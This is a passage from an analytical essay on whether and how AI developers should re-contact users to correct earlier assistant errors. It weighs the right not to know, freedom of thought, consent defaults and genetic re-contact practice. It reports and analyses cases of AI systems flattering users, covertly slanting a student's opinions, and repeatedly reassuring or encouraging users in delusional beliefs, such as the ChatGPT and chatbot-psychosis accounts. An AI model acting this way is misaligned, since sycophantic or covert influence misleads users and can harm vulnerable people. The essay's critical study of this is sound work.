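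A switch that turns off notifications protects a user from contact, but the assistant can still influence her opinions whenever she opens the app. A developer that honours the switch has therefore met only one of the three demands, and the other two are harder to turn into a setting.

### The right not to know

Medicine has the most developed rules about unwelcome facts. Article 10(2) of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), often called the Oviedo Convention, entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed." The convention's *Explanatory Report* calls this a right not to know and says that patients may have their own reasons for using it. For example, a patient can validly agree to have a cyst removed without wanting to learn what kind it is.

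Much of the debate is about inherited disease. *The relative importance of undesirable truths* gives the example of Francis and his son George, who may both carry the gene for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder. George wants a test, but Francis would rather not know. If George tests positive, Francis must have the gene too, and George would struggle to hide the result from him.

Defenders of the right disagree about its basis. Roberto Andorno bases it on autonomy. As *The Right to Know* explains his argument, someone who discloses unwanted information takes a decision away from the person it concerns. *Commentary* (2004), a reply to Andorno, agrees that unsolicited knowledge can be a serious psychological burden but starts from privacy. The difference could matter for nearly all users, because they have never said what they want to know. A right based on privacy could apply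 to someone who never had occasion to decide, while a right that protects a person's decision has little to protect until she has made one.

Critics reply that autonomy counts against the right, because people can't run their own lives while they are ignorant of facts that bear on them. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, trace the dispute to two ideas of autonomy. Defenders usually take it to mean doing what one wants, and opponents often take it to include a duty to govern oneself. They argue that the first idea can't support an unlimited right and the second can't justify rejecting the right altogether. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, adds that a patient may be obliged to learn something and still have a right not to be told it by a doctor. Suppose the woman in the medicine case had passed on the assistant's advice to her father,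 who takes the same blood thinner. She ought to read any correction for his sake, but that wouldn't entitle the developer to force one on her.

Article 10(3) of the Convention also allows national law to restrict the right in exceptional cases, in the patient's interests. The Council of Europe's report on the Convention gives the example of a patient who doesn't want to know about a predisposition to a disease, when knowing is the only way to take measures that might prevent it. A doctor may also have reason to speak when other people are at risk. The report leaves the decision to national law in each case.

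None of this counts against warning the woman about her two drugs. The right protects people who don't want to know, but she asked, which is good evidence that she wants the correct answer unless she has changed her mind. The correct answer would also let her prevent the harm.

The man in the discovery case may well prefer not to hear that his proof fails. But article 10 concerns information about a person's health, whereas the flaw is a fact about mathematics and the flattery a fact about the developer's product. He would need a much broader right not to know, which would let people keep any comforting mistake and would be hard to reconcile with the interests of the family who depend on his salary. The burden on him is still a reason to tell him gently and let him choose how much detail to read.

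Letting users choose whether to hear a correction is hard, because they can't refuse a particular fact without learning that there is something to refuse. A user who reads "We have found a problem with what we told you about your proof. Would you like to know more?" has already learned most of it. Geneticists face the same difficulty when they learn something new about an old test result, which is one reason to ask people for their wishes in advance.

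### Freedom of thought

Freedom of thought is the closest legal equivalent to the demand that others leave one's mind alone. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, protects it together with freedom of conscience and religion. The treaty lets governments restrict how people practise a religion, for reasons such as public safety, but allows no restriction on thought itself. In 1942, US Supreme Court Justice Frank Murphy called the freedom to think "absolute of its own nature" and said that even the most tyrannical government was powerless to control the mind's workings. Cheong quotes him to argue that AI systems now cast doubt on that confidence.

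Because the right is absolute, it has to be fairly narrow. If an open argument infringed it, nothing could justify the argument, and teachers, campaigners and friends would break the law every day. Lawyers therefore look for something worse than an attempt to persuade, such as coercion or hidden manipulation. In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right includes freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. That wording does not settle which alterations are impermissible.

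The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on attempts to change people's religious beliefs. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), Greek courts had convicted a Jehovah's Witness of proselytism after he visited an Orthodox cantor's wife and discussed religion with her. The European court found that the conviction violated his freedom of religion, which in principle includes trying to convince a neighbour. It distinguished such attempts from improper proselytism, which might involve offering material advantages or putting improper pressure on people in distress or need. Five years later, in *Larissis v. Greece*, it held that Greece could not punish air force officers for talking to civilians about their faith, but could punish them for pressing it on airmen under their command, who may find it hard to walk away from a conversation with an officer.

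By this standard, a message that openly gives the student one argument against the charge doesn't come close to infringing her freedom of thought. She knows who sent it and what it is for, and she can delete it. The message also falls outside Cheong's definition of manipulation, which covers only covert influence. A developer that secretly slanted the student's next hundred suggestions the other way would be much closer to an infringement, even if it meant to correct the first slant.

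The discovery case is less clear. The assistant has no rank over the man, and he can close the app, but he has come to depend on its opinion of him. If it used that dependence to talk him out of his belief, he might find it harder to resist than a householder would with a stranger at the door. A court would first have to decide whether the right applied, because human rights treaties bind states and apply to companies mainly through national law.

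### When safety overrides quiet

Existing rules allow some safety messages to reach people who never asked for them. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids automated or prerecorded calls to mobile phones without the recipient's prior consent, but exempts calls "made for emergency purposes". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, defines these as calls made necessary in "any situation affecting the health and safety of consumers". The FCC has long treated text messages as calls, and in 2024 it ruled that the Act's limits on artificial voices cover AI-generated voices.

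A call about serious bleeding seems to fit the FCC's definition, while one about spinach or congestion charges does not. But the FCC has sometimes read the exception strictly. In 2020, it exempted calls about Covid-19 only if they came from health-care providers or government officials and were purely informative, with no advertising. An AI developer is neither a provider nor an official, so it could not be sure the exception would apply. The limit on content is still a good model, so a warning about two drugs should not include an offer to upgrade to a more accurate assistant.

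The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, goes further and requires contact. Under article 35, a company that recalls a product or has to issue a safety warning must notify all affected consumers it can identify "directly and without undue delay". It must use any customer personal data it holds to do this. If it can't reach everyone directly, it must also publicise the notice through other channels. Article 36 requires written recall notices to avoid words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary" that could make the risk seem smaller.

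An assistant's answer probably doesn't count as a product under the regulation, but one provision suggests how a developer could send safety warnings to users who otherwise want to be left alone. Companies that run product registration or loyalty schemes must let customers give separate contact details for safety messages, and may use those details only for that purpose. A customer can then refuse all advertising and still be warned that her toaster might catch fire. By contrast, the order in *Rowan* followed a complaint about an advertisement but stopped everything from that sender, and the Court didn't discuss what would happen if the sender later had a danger to report.

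The American exception and the European duty both apply only when there is danger, and neither requires consent to the warning. They would support sending one message to the woman in the medicine case even if she had switched off the assistant's briefings and reminders, because switching those off does not mean she would rather risk a bleed than be warned. The case for writing to her would be much weaker if she had been asked specifically about safety warnings and had refused them. The rules do not support reopening the student's opinion, because it puts nobody in danger.

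### How agents justify writing first

Agents that start conversations already have to decide when an unrequested message is justified. Feng and colleagues found that, in the open-source projects they studied, assistants generally required a message to be useful. GAIA acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking, and ignores intentions the user has only mentioned. Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given the user's priorities and the time. Companions could write with no task in mind. Miru treats a long silence as a reason to send a light greeting, and N.E.K.O invites people to play small games.

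A user can dismiss a reminder as unhelpful, but she can't judge a companion's "thinking of you" message that way, because it isn't meant to help. Feng and colleagues suggest that declining such a message may feel more like rebuffing someone than switching off a feature. A correction belongs with reminders, because the user can judge it by whether it tells her something she needs. If a companion put a correction inside a greeting, she would find it harder to refuse the next correction.

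The projects also differ in what they do when there is no clear decision to message the user. Sentient's code holds notifications back during quiet hours. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends messages by default. Its model has to produce a specific marker to stay silent, and the program sends anything else it writes to the user's phone. A model that rambled or misformatted its reply would therefore send a message by accident. This would be a poor default for corrections, since a garbled warning about medicines could itself cause harm.

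Refusals fare differently again:

| Project | What happens after the user says no |
|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The code waits longer before the next invitation to a game |
| Leon (assistant) | A model decides whether the reply was a refusal; if so, similar suggestions become rarer |
| GAIA (assistant) | The prompt tells the model not to repeat the offer |
| Miru (companion) | The user's response goes into a record of the relationship |

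Leon's approach departs furthest from *Rowan*, where the point of the law was that nobody could second-guess the recipient. A model that treats "maybe later" as a refusal may keep useful messages from her, and one that treats "no thanks" as hesitation will keep writing to her. Miru's record has a different fault, which is that the agent may treat a user's refusal of a message as information about how close they are. Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store refusals as fixed rules and send nothing unless the model has positively decided to.

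The reminders that California's SB 243 requires do little to settle these matters. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. They knew they were talking to an AI and still felt that their agents made choices of their own. One had set the timer that woke her agent, but when the agent used the time to look up a school she had once regretted not attending, she believed it had decided to do so. Someone who feels this way might take a scheduled correction as a sign that the agent had been worrying about her.

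### The record a correction needs

A developer that wants to correct an old answer needs to know what its assistant said and to whom, whereas a leafleter needs only an address. To contact only the people who still believe the error, the developer also needs to know what they believe. It could therefore end up monitoring its users more closely while trying to treat them better.

The open-source projects show how far such records can go. GAIA's memory accepts the user's statements as evidence about her and excludes the assistant's claims, so that its guesses aren't later treated as facts. This is a sensible protection, but the memory wouldn't show that the assistant had given her a false answer. Miru stores its model's impressions of the user, which she never confirmed. A developer trying to track beliefs would be drawn towards Miru's method, but its records would often be wrong, given how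 poorly models predicted individual belief changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

Even an accurate record of beliefs would be intrusive. Warren and Brandeis held that each person ordinarily has the right to decide how far to share their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" with others. The student shared an essay with her assistant, but a note in her file that she now supports the congestion charge would be an inference about her politics. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, as it does health data.

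The record could also serve other purposes. Cheong warns that remembering past conversations makes an AI better at personal engagement and potentially at manipulation. A list of users who accepted a false claim about painkillers also identifies people who tend to believe the assistant, and an advertiser might pay well for it. Thieves could steal it, and a court could order the company to hand it over.

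A developer can reduce these privacy risks by keeping less data. A retraction should go to everyone who received the false answer, whatever they now think, so the developer doesn't need to record anyone's beliefs. For the medicine case, the developer could keep a short entry with the two drugs, the date and the version of the answer, and discard the rest of the chat. It could also store that entry only on the woman's phone. The phone would regularly download a list of faulty answers, compare it with its own entries and warn her of any match. The developer would never learn that she had asked. Some contact-tracing apps worked much like this during the Covid-19 pandemic. The method suits a single false sentence better than the essay case, where the fault lies in a pattern across a hundred suggestions, but a phone could at least record that its owner had used the slanted version.

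Developers need to record refusals too. Otherwise, they will write again to a user who asked never to hear about old mistakes. The record can be very small, and it shouldn't include her reasons or a model's guesses about them.

Deleting a chat should end the developer's involvement with it, but the data may not be erased straight away. Leon, for example, marks a record as deleted and erases it only after a set period. Suppose the woman deleted her chat about the two drugs, and the developer found the fault while a copy remained. A warning could prevent a serious bleed, but it would also reveal that the developer still had a conversation she thought was gone. The danger justifies the warning, and the same message should tell her why the developer still had the copy and when it will erase it.

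## Consent and opt-in corrections

Consent would remove much of the case against re-contact. A correction that the user has agreed to receive is not paternalistic on Gerald Dworkin's definition, and it does not infringe any right to be left alone. But whenever the developer asks for her consent, the answer she can give will be incomplete in some way.

### Three moments for asking

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces the usual conditions of consent (information, capacity and free choice) to medicine. European data protection law also lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires separate consent for each purpose. A developer that wants permission to send corrections could ask before any error is found, after finding an error but before describing it, or after the user has read the correction.

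A user who is asked for consent before any error has occurred is under no pressure and can easily say no, but she knows little about what she is agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin write about people who let a company train a generative system on their data or voice. Nobody can foresee everything such a system will produce, and it keeps changing after the person has agreed. Similarly, someone who opts in to corrections in January can't know that the message in June will be about her blood thinner. Still, she has agreed only to be told something, which exposes her to much less than lending out her voice would. She can consent without knowing which error will be corrected, but she needs to know what kinds of messages may come, how they will reach her and for how long.

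Consent can also become outdated. Dutch laboratory geneticists interviewed for *Reinterpretation, reclassification, and its downstream effects* doubted that patients understand how open-ended their agreement is. One wondered "if they realize that they can be contacted two years later." A yearly reminder with a switch to turn corrections on or off would solve most of this problem with little effort.

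Once a user has read a correction, she has all the information she lacked, but it is too late to refuse it. Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patients for *Not Forgotten* who had learned that a genetic test result now meant something different, and many took the news as a sign of continuing care. Such approval suggests that another message would be welcome, but it can't serve as permission for the one already sent. The interviews may also overstate approval if patients who resented the contact were less willing to take part. After a correction, the AI can usefully ask whether the user wants to hear about other mistakes.

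### Asking without giving the answer away

The most promising time to ask for consent seems to be after the developer has found a mistake but before it tells the user, because by then it knows what it wants permission for. But asking the user whether she wants to hear about a mistake tells her that there was one, a problem that also arises with the right not to know.

How much users can infer from being asked whether they want a correction depends on who else is asked. If the developer asks only the 2,000 people who got the wrong answer about the two drugs, any of them who knows this can be certain that she is affected. If it also asks 18,000 users chosen at random, the chance falls to one in ten. If it asks all 200 million users, the chance is one in 100,000, so she learns almost nothing from being asked, but the developer has interrupted 200 million people for the sake of 2,000. It could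 avoid the interruption by putting the question somewhere users will see it anyway, such as the account setup page, but it would then be asking before it has found an error.

Iceland tried something similar with a variant of the gene BRCA2 that greatly raises the risk of breast and other cancers. The company deCODE Genetics had collected DNA from much of the population for research and could tell who carried the variant. According to a report on Island.is, a committee opposed notifying the carriers because they had a right not to know. In 2018 the company instead opened a website where any adult could ask for their result. People registered, agreed to the conditions and received a text message a few weeks later when their result was ready. By the end of May 2019, about 34,000 people had received the text, and only 352 of them carried the variant. Neither the public invitation nor the text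 revealed whether a person was a carrier.

A question that reveals nothing about the correction is hard to answer sensibly. "There is an update to something we discussed" could refer to spinach or to blood thinners, and a user might decline the second believing it was the first. Adding "it concerns a risk to your health" would let her refuse knowingly, but it would reveal more. In the medicine case, revealing more does no harm and asking only delays the warning, so the developer should send it without asking. In the essay case, the question would be nearly as long as the disclosure. Only the man in the discovery case could be hurt by the question itself. If he learns that something is wrong with the assistant's view of his proof and then declines to hear more, he has the bad news without an explanation.

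### How genetics handles a revised result

A genetic test looks for variants, places where a person's DNA differs from the usual sequence. Laboratories sort variants into five classes, from pathogenic (likely to cause disease) through uncertain to benign, and reclassify some as evidence accumulates. Sentell and Zawati (2025) report in *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* that one analysis of more than 1.9 million hereditary cancer tests found that 4.7 per cent of classifications changed over two decades, and that most of the changes were downgrades.

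Some corrections come too late to inform a decision. *The Responsibility to Recontact Research Participants After Reinterpretation* (Bombard, Brothers and colleagues, 2019) mentions four women who had their breasts or ovaries removed while carrying a genetic variant of uncertain significance that laboratories later judged benign. For two, the main recorded reason was a strong family history of breast cancer, so earlier news might not have changed their minds.

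The American Society of Human Genetics has a statement on when researchers should go back to people who have already received a result. It bases a limited duty to do so on truthfulness, since the researchers may now know that what they said was not true. The duty is stronger if the consent form led people to expect further contact, the project still has funding, the new interpretation is fairly certain, and it would probably change someone's medical care. Researchers don't have to search the literature for errors in their old results, but if they come across an important one, they should try to reach the person within six months.

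Under the statement, researchers should explain at the outset that interpretations can change, and let people refuse all future contact. Anyone who agreed to receive results has, by implication, agreed to receive revised results of the same type. Researchers then offer the new result, which the person may still decline. The offer reveals that something has changed but not in which direction, so the news could be good, such as a downgrade from pathogenic. A user who hears that her assistant made a mistake has much less reason to expect good news.

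The rule about implied consent applies well to the medicine case. The woman asked whether the two drugs were safe together, so she agreed to receive an answer, and the corrected answer is the same type of result. The student in the essay case agreed to receive help with her sentences. A report on how the assistant affected her opinions is a different kind of message, and nothing she did implies that she agreed to it.

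Later guidance spreads the responsibility more widely. Goh (2024), in *Canadian College of Medical Geneticists*, describes re-contact as a duty that no law imposes but that laboratories, clinicians and patients may share. Sentell and Zawati explain that under the Canadian advice, clinicians "pull" updates by asking for them, and laboratories "push" important ones without being asked. An AI developer is in the position of both laboratory and clinician. Its users can't do much of this work, because someone who believes a false answer has no particular reason to ask for an update.

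Most patients want to be told about new findings that affect their care. In surveys that Bombard and colleagues reviewed, between 69 and 97 per cent held doctors responsible for telling them about developments that could improve their own or their family's care. *Systematic reanalysis of genomic data by diagnostic laboratories* (van der Geest, Maeckelberghe and colleagues, 2024) reports that when one team contacted 61 families about reanalysing their data, two refused. Carrieri, Dheensa and colleagues (2017) interviewed 41 people for *Recontacting in clinical practice*, and most thought re-contact desirable, though they disagreed about which news should prompt it. All these people were thinking of health news from a clinic. Their answers support a warning about blood thinners, but provide very little evidence about whether a student wants to hear that her writing assistant favoured a congestion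 charge.

Sentell and Zawati report that most genetics professionals in one survey saw no need to ask permission again before reinterpreting a result, while patients preferred explicit consent. In *Recontact in clinical practice*, a survey of 20 British genetics services, 12 said they did not routinely ask patients about re-contact when obtaining consent for a test, and eight never recorded patients' preferences. Asked hypothetically, 14 of the 20 said there could be reasons to contact even patients who had said they did not want to be contacted. Doheny (2021), in *Recontacting in medical genetics*, explains that clinicians could justify this if the new information affected someone's treatment.

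That willingness is easier to defend because patients who refuse in advance don't know what they are refusing. Professionals in the focus groups for *DNA sequencing in oncology* thought it harmful to contact people who don't want it, but they also doubted the value of asking early, since preferences change and nobody can predict future discoveries. Some patients there wanted news that mattered to their relatives' health passed on even against their own wishes. A refusal should therefore count for more when the person knew roughly what she was turning down. If a user once switched off "messages about past chats", that should count for less than if she reads "this concerns a serious drug interaction" and still declines.

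### Who is missed and who is disturbed

A developer that asks users in advance whether they want corrections has to decide what happens to those who don't answer, and most won't. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) reports that 86 per cent of new employees at an American company joined its pension plan when they were enrolled automatically, compared with 49 per cent of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. *To Opt-In or Opt-Out?* (Bellman, Johnson and Lohse, 2001) reports the same pattern for permission to make contact. When people who had filled in an online health survey were asked whether they could be notified of others, about half agreed if they had to tick a box to say yes, and nearly everyone did if they had to tick a box to say no.

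The share of users who accept corrections under an opt-in or opt-out default doesn't show how many want them. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42 per cent agreed when they had to opt in, 82 per cent when they had to opt out to refuse, and 79 per cent when they had to choose with neither option preselected. At least for organ donation, opting in seems to miss many people who would agree if they had to answer. A developer could likewise require users to accept or decline corrections during account set-up, though some would pick either option just to get past the page.

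Using the invented figures from the medicine case, warning everyone would save four people from a serious bleed. If only half had opted in to corrections, the warning would save two.

Other designs make different mistakes:

| Design | Who is missed | Who is disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Users who never touched the setting, including many who would have agreed | Only people who agreed, some of whom have since changed their minds |
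| Opt-out | Users who refused, perhaps with something trivial in mind | Users who would have refused but never found the setting |
| Tiers by severity | Users whose danger the developer did not recognise | Users for whom a serious error happens to be harmless |
| Correction log | Users who don't think to look | Nobody |
| Notice on returning to the subject | Users who never raise the subject again | Users who came back for something else |

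The Icelandic website gives some idea of how many people a log would miss, since it too depends on people coming to look. Stefansdottir, Thorolfsdottir and colleagues (2020), in *Web-based return of BRCA2 research results*, report that about 19 per cent of adults of Icelandic origin registered in the first year, helped by heavy media coverage. They estimate that 0.7 to 0.8 per cent of people carry the variant, which would mean about 1,700 to 1,900 adult carriers. The site identified 352 of them, or roughly a fifth, and a page of corrections in an app's settings would probably reach a smaller share of the people it concerns.

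British patients whom Doheny cites said they could not be expected to initiate contact, because they wouldn't know when there was something to ask about. They also worried that having the option to ask could make people dwell on an illness they had put behind them. Even a log may therefore disturb a few anxious users who check it every week.

A notice that appears when a user returns to the subject works well for people who are still uncertain. The woman with the sore knee is no longer uncertain, because the assistant told her the drugs were safe. She is therefore the user least likely to ask again and see the notice.

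Tiers work better because they reserve interruptions for the errors that matter. Bombard and colleagues strongly recommend individual contact when a revised result could affect treatment, but think a newsletter is probably enough when the change matters little to the person's care or the condition under study. Australian guidance uses a similar threshold for contacting genetic relatives who never took a test. According to *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk*, the risk must be serious, and telling the relative must make it possible to reduce or prevent that risk. The medicine case meets both conditions, while the iron case meets neither. The essay case belongs with messages that users choose to receive.

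A developer that sorts its own errors by severity may be tempted to rate them as minor. Bombard and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with researchers, who might call a correction impracticable when it was only inconvenient, and they wanted an ethics board to decide. A developer could ask an outside panel of pharmacists and doctors to rate errors about medicines.

Opt-out is hard to describe as consent, because European law requires consent to be a clear affirmative act, and silence isn't one. The law also recognises other grounds for using people's data, as Pistilli and Trevelin point out. A developer that sends safety warnings by default should therefore justify them by the danger they prevent, and use the word "consent" only for corrections that users chose.

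How people are contacted also affects whether they respond. In a Dutch study that Bombard and colleagues describe, clinicians told parents about new tests that might explain their child's condition. Of the 151 parents they telephoned, 36 per cent made an appointment, compared with 4 per cent of the 52 they wrote to. But a call is harder to ignore at a bad moment. A woman interviewed for *Exploring the impact of the reclassification of a hereditary cancer syndrome gene* appreciated the personal touch, but she had friends visiting and was hurriedly dressing as she heard her result. Most people in that study whose first result was pathogenic hadn't known it could change, while most of those with an uncertain result had. AI users are probably like the first group, since a confident answer gives them no hint that a correction may follow.

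### When the belief shapes the refusal

No setting solves the discovery case. Suppose the man, when asked, said he wants no corrections, least of all from people who can't follow his mathematics. He knows roughly what he is refusing, and nobody pressed him. But he refuses because he thinks the proof works, and that belief comes largely from the assistant telling him so for weeks, so his refusal looks like another effect of the flattery.

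Even if the developer concludes that the user's refusal is void, as consent obtained by fraud would be, it still doesn't have his permission. It is in the same position as before it asked. It can justify one honest message about its own product's fault, for the same reasons that would have applied if he had never replied, but a third or fourth message would need his agreement whether or not he had refused.

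Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several substitutes for consent when a person won't give it. One is an instruction the person gave earlier. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, and orders them to ignore him when he begs for release. In a similar arrangement, which psychiatrists call a Ulysses contract, a person who has episodes of mania writes down, while well, what others should do during the next episode, even if she objects at the time. In a British survey of people with bipolar disorder, published by Tania Gergel and colleagues in 2021, 82 per cent of the 565 who explained their views endorsed such directives. Most of those in favour said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

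Few people who open an account with an assistant expect it to convince them that they are mathematical geniuses, so hardly anyone would think to ask for a correction in advance. A developer could offer users an instruction to opt into, such as "If you find that you praised my work without good reason, tell me once, even if I have said I don't want to hear it." This instruction depends on the assistant's own behavior, which the developer can check, whereas one that began "if I lose touch with reality" would require the assistant to diagnose the user.

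A binding instruction that the user can never cancel also takes away his freedom to withdraw, which consent is supposed to protect, but one he can cancel immediately isn't binding. A delay before cancellation takes effect is a reasonable compromise. GAMSTOP, a British scheme, lets people block themselves from gambling websites for six months or longer and won't lift the ban early. Two weeks would probably be enough for a correction, provided the user was told about the delay when he agreed to it.

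Odysseus also had the advantage of a crew who could not be swayed by the song, because they had wax in their ears, and who had nothing to gain from his staying on the rocks. The developer, however, gains if the user keeps paying for an assistant that admires him. The user might do better to name a sister or colleague whom the developer may contact if it discovers such a fault in the assistant.

Without an instruction, the developer could ask what the man's earlier self would have wanted. Carroll and colleagues showed with Bob that an initial self is not always the better judge, but here the developer need not guess. If the man's first message asked whether his idea was any good, he wanted to know, and the assistant has never given him an honest answer. By the reasoning the geneticists use, that request covers a corrected answer to the same question, but not a sustained effort to get him to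 accept it.

Hypothetical consent goes further and relies on what a person would agree to if he were thinking clearly. Kári Stefánsson, deCODE's chief executive, used something like it when he argued for telling every carrier in Iceland. He told a reporter that people send search parties after someone lost in the highlands "without asking their permission", according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Hypothetical consent works for the lost hiker because nobody can reach her to ask, and almost everyone lost in the highlands wants to be found. But Icelanders could be asked whether they wanted to be told, and they were asked through the website.

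The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". There may be good reasons to treat a person in a way he would agree to, but those reasons justify the treatment, and his imagined agreement adds nothing. Relying on imagined agreement is also risky in practice, because anyone convinced that a person is wrong can easily imagine a clear-headed version of him who agrees with them.

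### What happened when people discounted refusals

From the early 1970s, thousands of young Americans joined new religious movements such as the Unification Church and the Children of God, and some parents concluded that the groups had brainwashed their children. Ted Patrick and others offered a remedy called deprogramming, in which they seized a member, held him in a house or motel room, and argued with him for days until he renounced the group. If he said he had joined freely and was happy, they treated this as a symptom of brainwashing. Some parents obtained court orders giving them temporary custody of their adult children, until in 1977 a California appeals court overturned such orders for five members of the Unification Church.

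Under the brainwashing theory, a member had no way to show that he meant what he said. The theory also poorly explained why people stayed. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain, where the brainwashing supposedly took place. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did had left within a few years without anyone removing them by force.

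Forced deprogramming more or less ended in the United States with the case of Jason Scott. He was 18 and belonged to a Pentecostal church in Washington State that his mother had left. She hired Rick Ross, who had already persuaded her two younger sons to leave it. In January 1991, Ross's associates seized Scott and took him to a house on the coast, where they kept him for five days while Ross argued with him. Scott pretended to give in. When they took him out to dinner to celebrate, he escaped and called the police. A jury acquitted Ross of a criminal charge, but in 1995 another jury awarded Scott nearly five million dollars against Ross, two associates and the Cult Awareness Network, whose volunteer had referred his mother to Ross. The award drove the network into bankruptcy.

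A developer that treats the man's refusals as symptoms would, like the deprogrammers, never have to stop. The resemblance is only in the reasoning, since a message on a phone is very different from five days in a locked house, and a developer has no power to hold anybody. Scott's pretence shows another weakness of the method. Under enough pressure, people say whatever will make it stop, so the deprogrammers could not tell whether someone had changed his mind or was pretending. If a developer keeps sending messages until the user taps "I understand", it will get many taps, but they will be weak evidence that users have changed their minds.

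Later gratitude does not prove that the method was right either. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Trudy Solomon found that former Unification Church members who had been deprogrammed and stayed in touch with anti-cult groups were more likely to say that the church had brainwashed them. People who left on their own tended to judge the church less harshly. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 such people for a 1984 paper. Two thirds said they were wiser for the experience, and only 9 per cent said the group had duped or brainwashed them. The two sets of people may have differed from the start, but some of the deprogrammed had probably also learned their account of the past from the people who changed their minds.

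Exit counselling gradually replaced deprogramming. A family asks a counsellor, often a former member, to talk to their relative. The counsellor says who he is and why he has come, describes what the group doesn't tell its recruits, and leaves the relative to decide. The first meeting may come as a surprise, so the method doesn't require prior consent to every contact, but the counsellor must stop whenever the relative wants to end the conversation.

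The developer of the man's assistant could follow the same pattern. In one message, it could identify itself, admit that the assistant praised nearly everything, point out the line where the proof fails, and offer to pay a mathematician of his choosing to check it. If he declines, the offer can stay open in his account without anyone mentioning it again. Vigdís Stefánsdóttir, an Icelandic genetic counsellor, takes a similar approach with people who never collect their test results despite repeated attempts to reach them. "Then I let it go," she says in FORCE's *The right not to know when not knowing is dangerous*, because she assumes they aren't ready.

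Under that approach, he may resign from his job before he is ready. But people do change their minds on their own when they can get an independent opinion. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025), by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman in The New York Times, describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. He spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 discussing a supposed mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT. He asked more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He finally described the idea to Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance that it was real as near zero, and he stopped believing in it. A correction from the developer in the first week would have answered a question he was already asking.

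### When capacity is in doubt

Some users may be too ill for their refusals to count as much as usual. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Joseph Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the idea. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medicine. Three months later, after stopping the medicine, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots intensively, she became ill again. A single case can't show how much the chatbot contributed, since lack of sleep and stimulants can both bring on psychosis.

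*Playing with the dials of belief* places such illnesses at the far end of a spectrum. Clinicians see the delusions, but many more users report a gradual drift in their views, or a sense of revelation that changes how they live without amounting to psychosis. The paper proposes that a system's memory and manner towards users affect how much weight they give to what it says. This is a theory of how influence works, not a measure of how common these states are. If it is right, there is no natural line between the man in the discovery case and Pierre's patient, and a developer can't tell which users are deluded and which are merely mistaken by reading their chats.

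England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a sensible test for when a person is unable to make a particular decision. She lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision doesn't show otherwise. So a man who believes a bad proof about prime numbers can still have the capacity to decide whether to read an email about them.

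A person's lack of capacity doesn't entitle the developer to decide for her. In medicine, that decision goes to people who answer to a court and have to act in her best interests. A correction from the developer could also do harm, because someone with a delusion may fit the message into it, for instance as proof that the company is trying to silence her brother. Where the chats suggest immediate danger, the developer has reason to involve emergency services or a contact she has named, but the purpose would be to protect her life, not to correct her beliefs.

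The developer can stop the assistant from reinforcing the belief in later conversations without anyone's consent, since users are not entitled to flattery or to being told that the dead are speaking. Pierre's patient went back to chatbots after she left hospital, and her illness returned while she was using them. Repairing the assistant would at least have removed one possible cause. The developer should tell users that it has changed the assistant's manner, because a companion that suddenly becomes less warm without explanation could frighten the people who depend on it most.

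## How people have been contacted after the fact

Social media companies and academics have written to millions of people about things those people had read, liked or cited. Hardly any recipients had asked to be contacted, and the senders seldom checked whether the messages changed anyone's mind. AI companies have done much less of this, so most of the practical lessons come from outside the AI industry.

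### Twitter's emails about Russian accounts

Around the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation linked to the Russian government, ran thousands of Twitter accounts, many of them posing as Americans. Twitter later suspended them. In January 2018, over a year after the vote, it began emailing people in the United States who had followed one of the accounts, or had liked or retweeted its posts during the election period. Twitter described "a propaganda effort" in the email and said it was writing "purely for your own information purposes" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2018).

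The email told each recipient that she had followed one of the suspended accounts or liked or retweeted one of their posts, but not which of the three she had done or what the content was about. Twitter did not name the accounts, and nobody could look up the posts because they had disappeared with the suspensions. In its public announcement, Twitter (2018) reported that only about 8.4 per cent of the accounts' posts in the period it investigated concerned the election, so some recipients may have liked only jokes or other non-political posts. The email might have made a recipient warier of Twitter, but it gave her no particular opinion to reconsider.

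A vague message about foreign propaganda can also sound like an accusation. One recipient complained in a blog post, *Jack Dorsey and Twitter Why Are You Harrassing Me?* (Jarvik, 2018), that the email was unsolicited and that he "took it as malicious". This is only one person's reaction, and people who weren't bothered by the email had little reason to blog about it.

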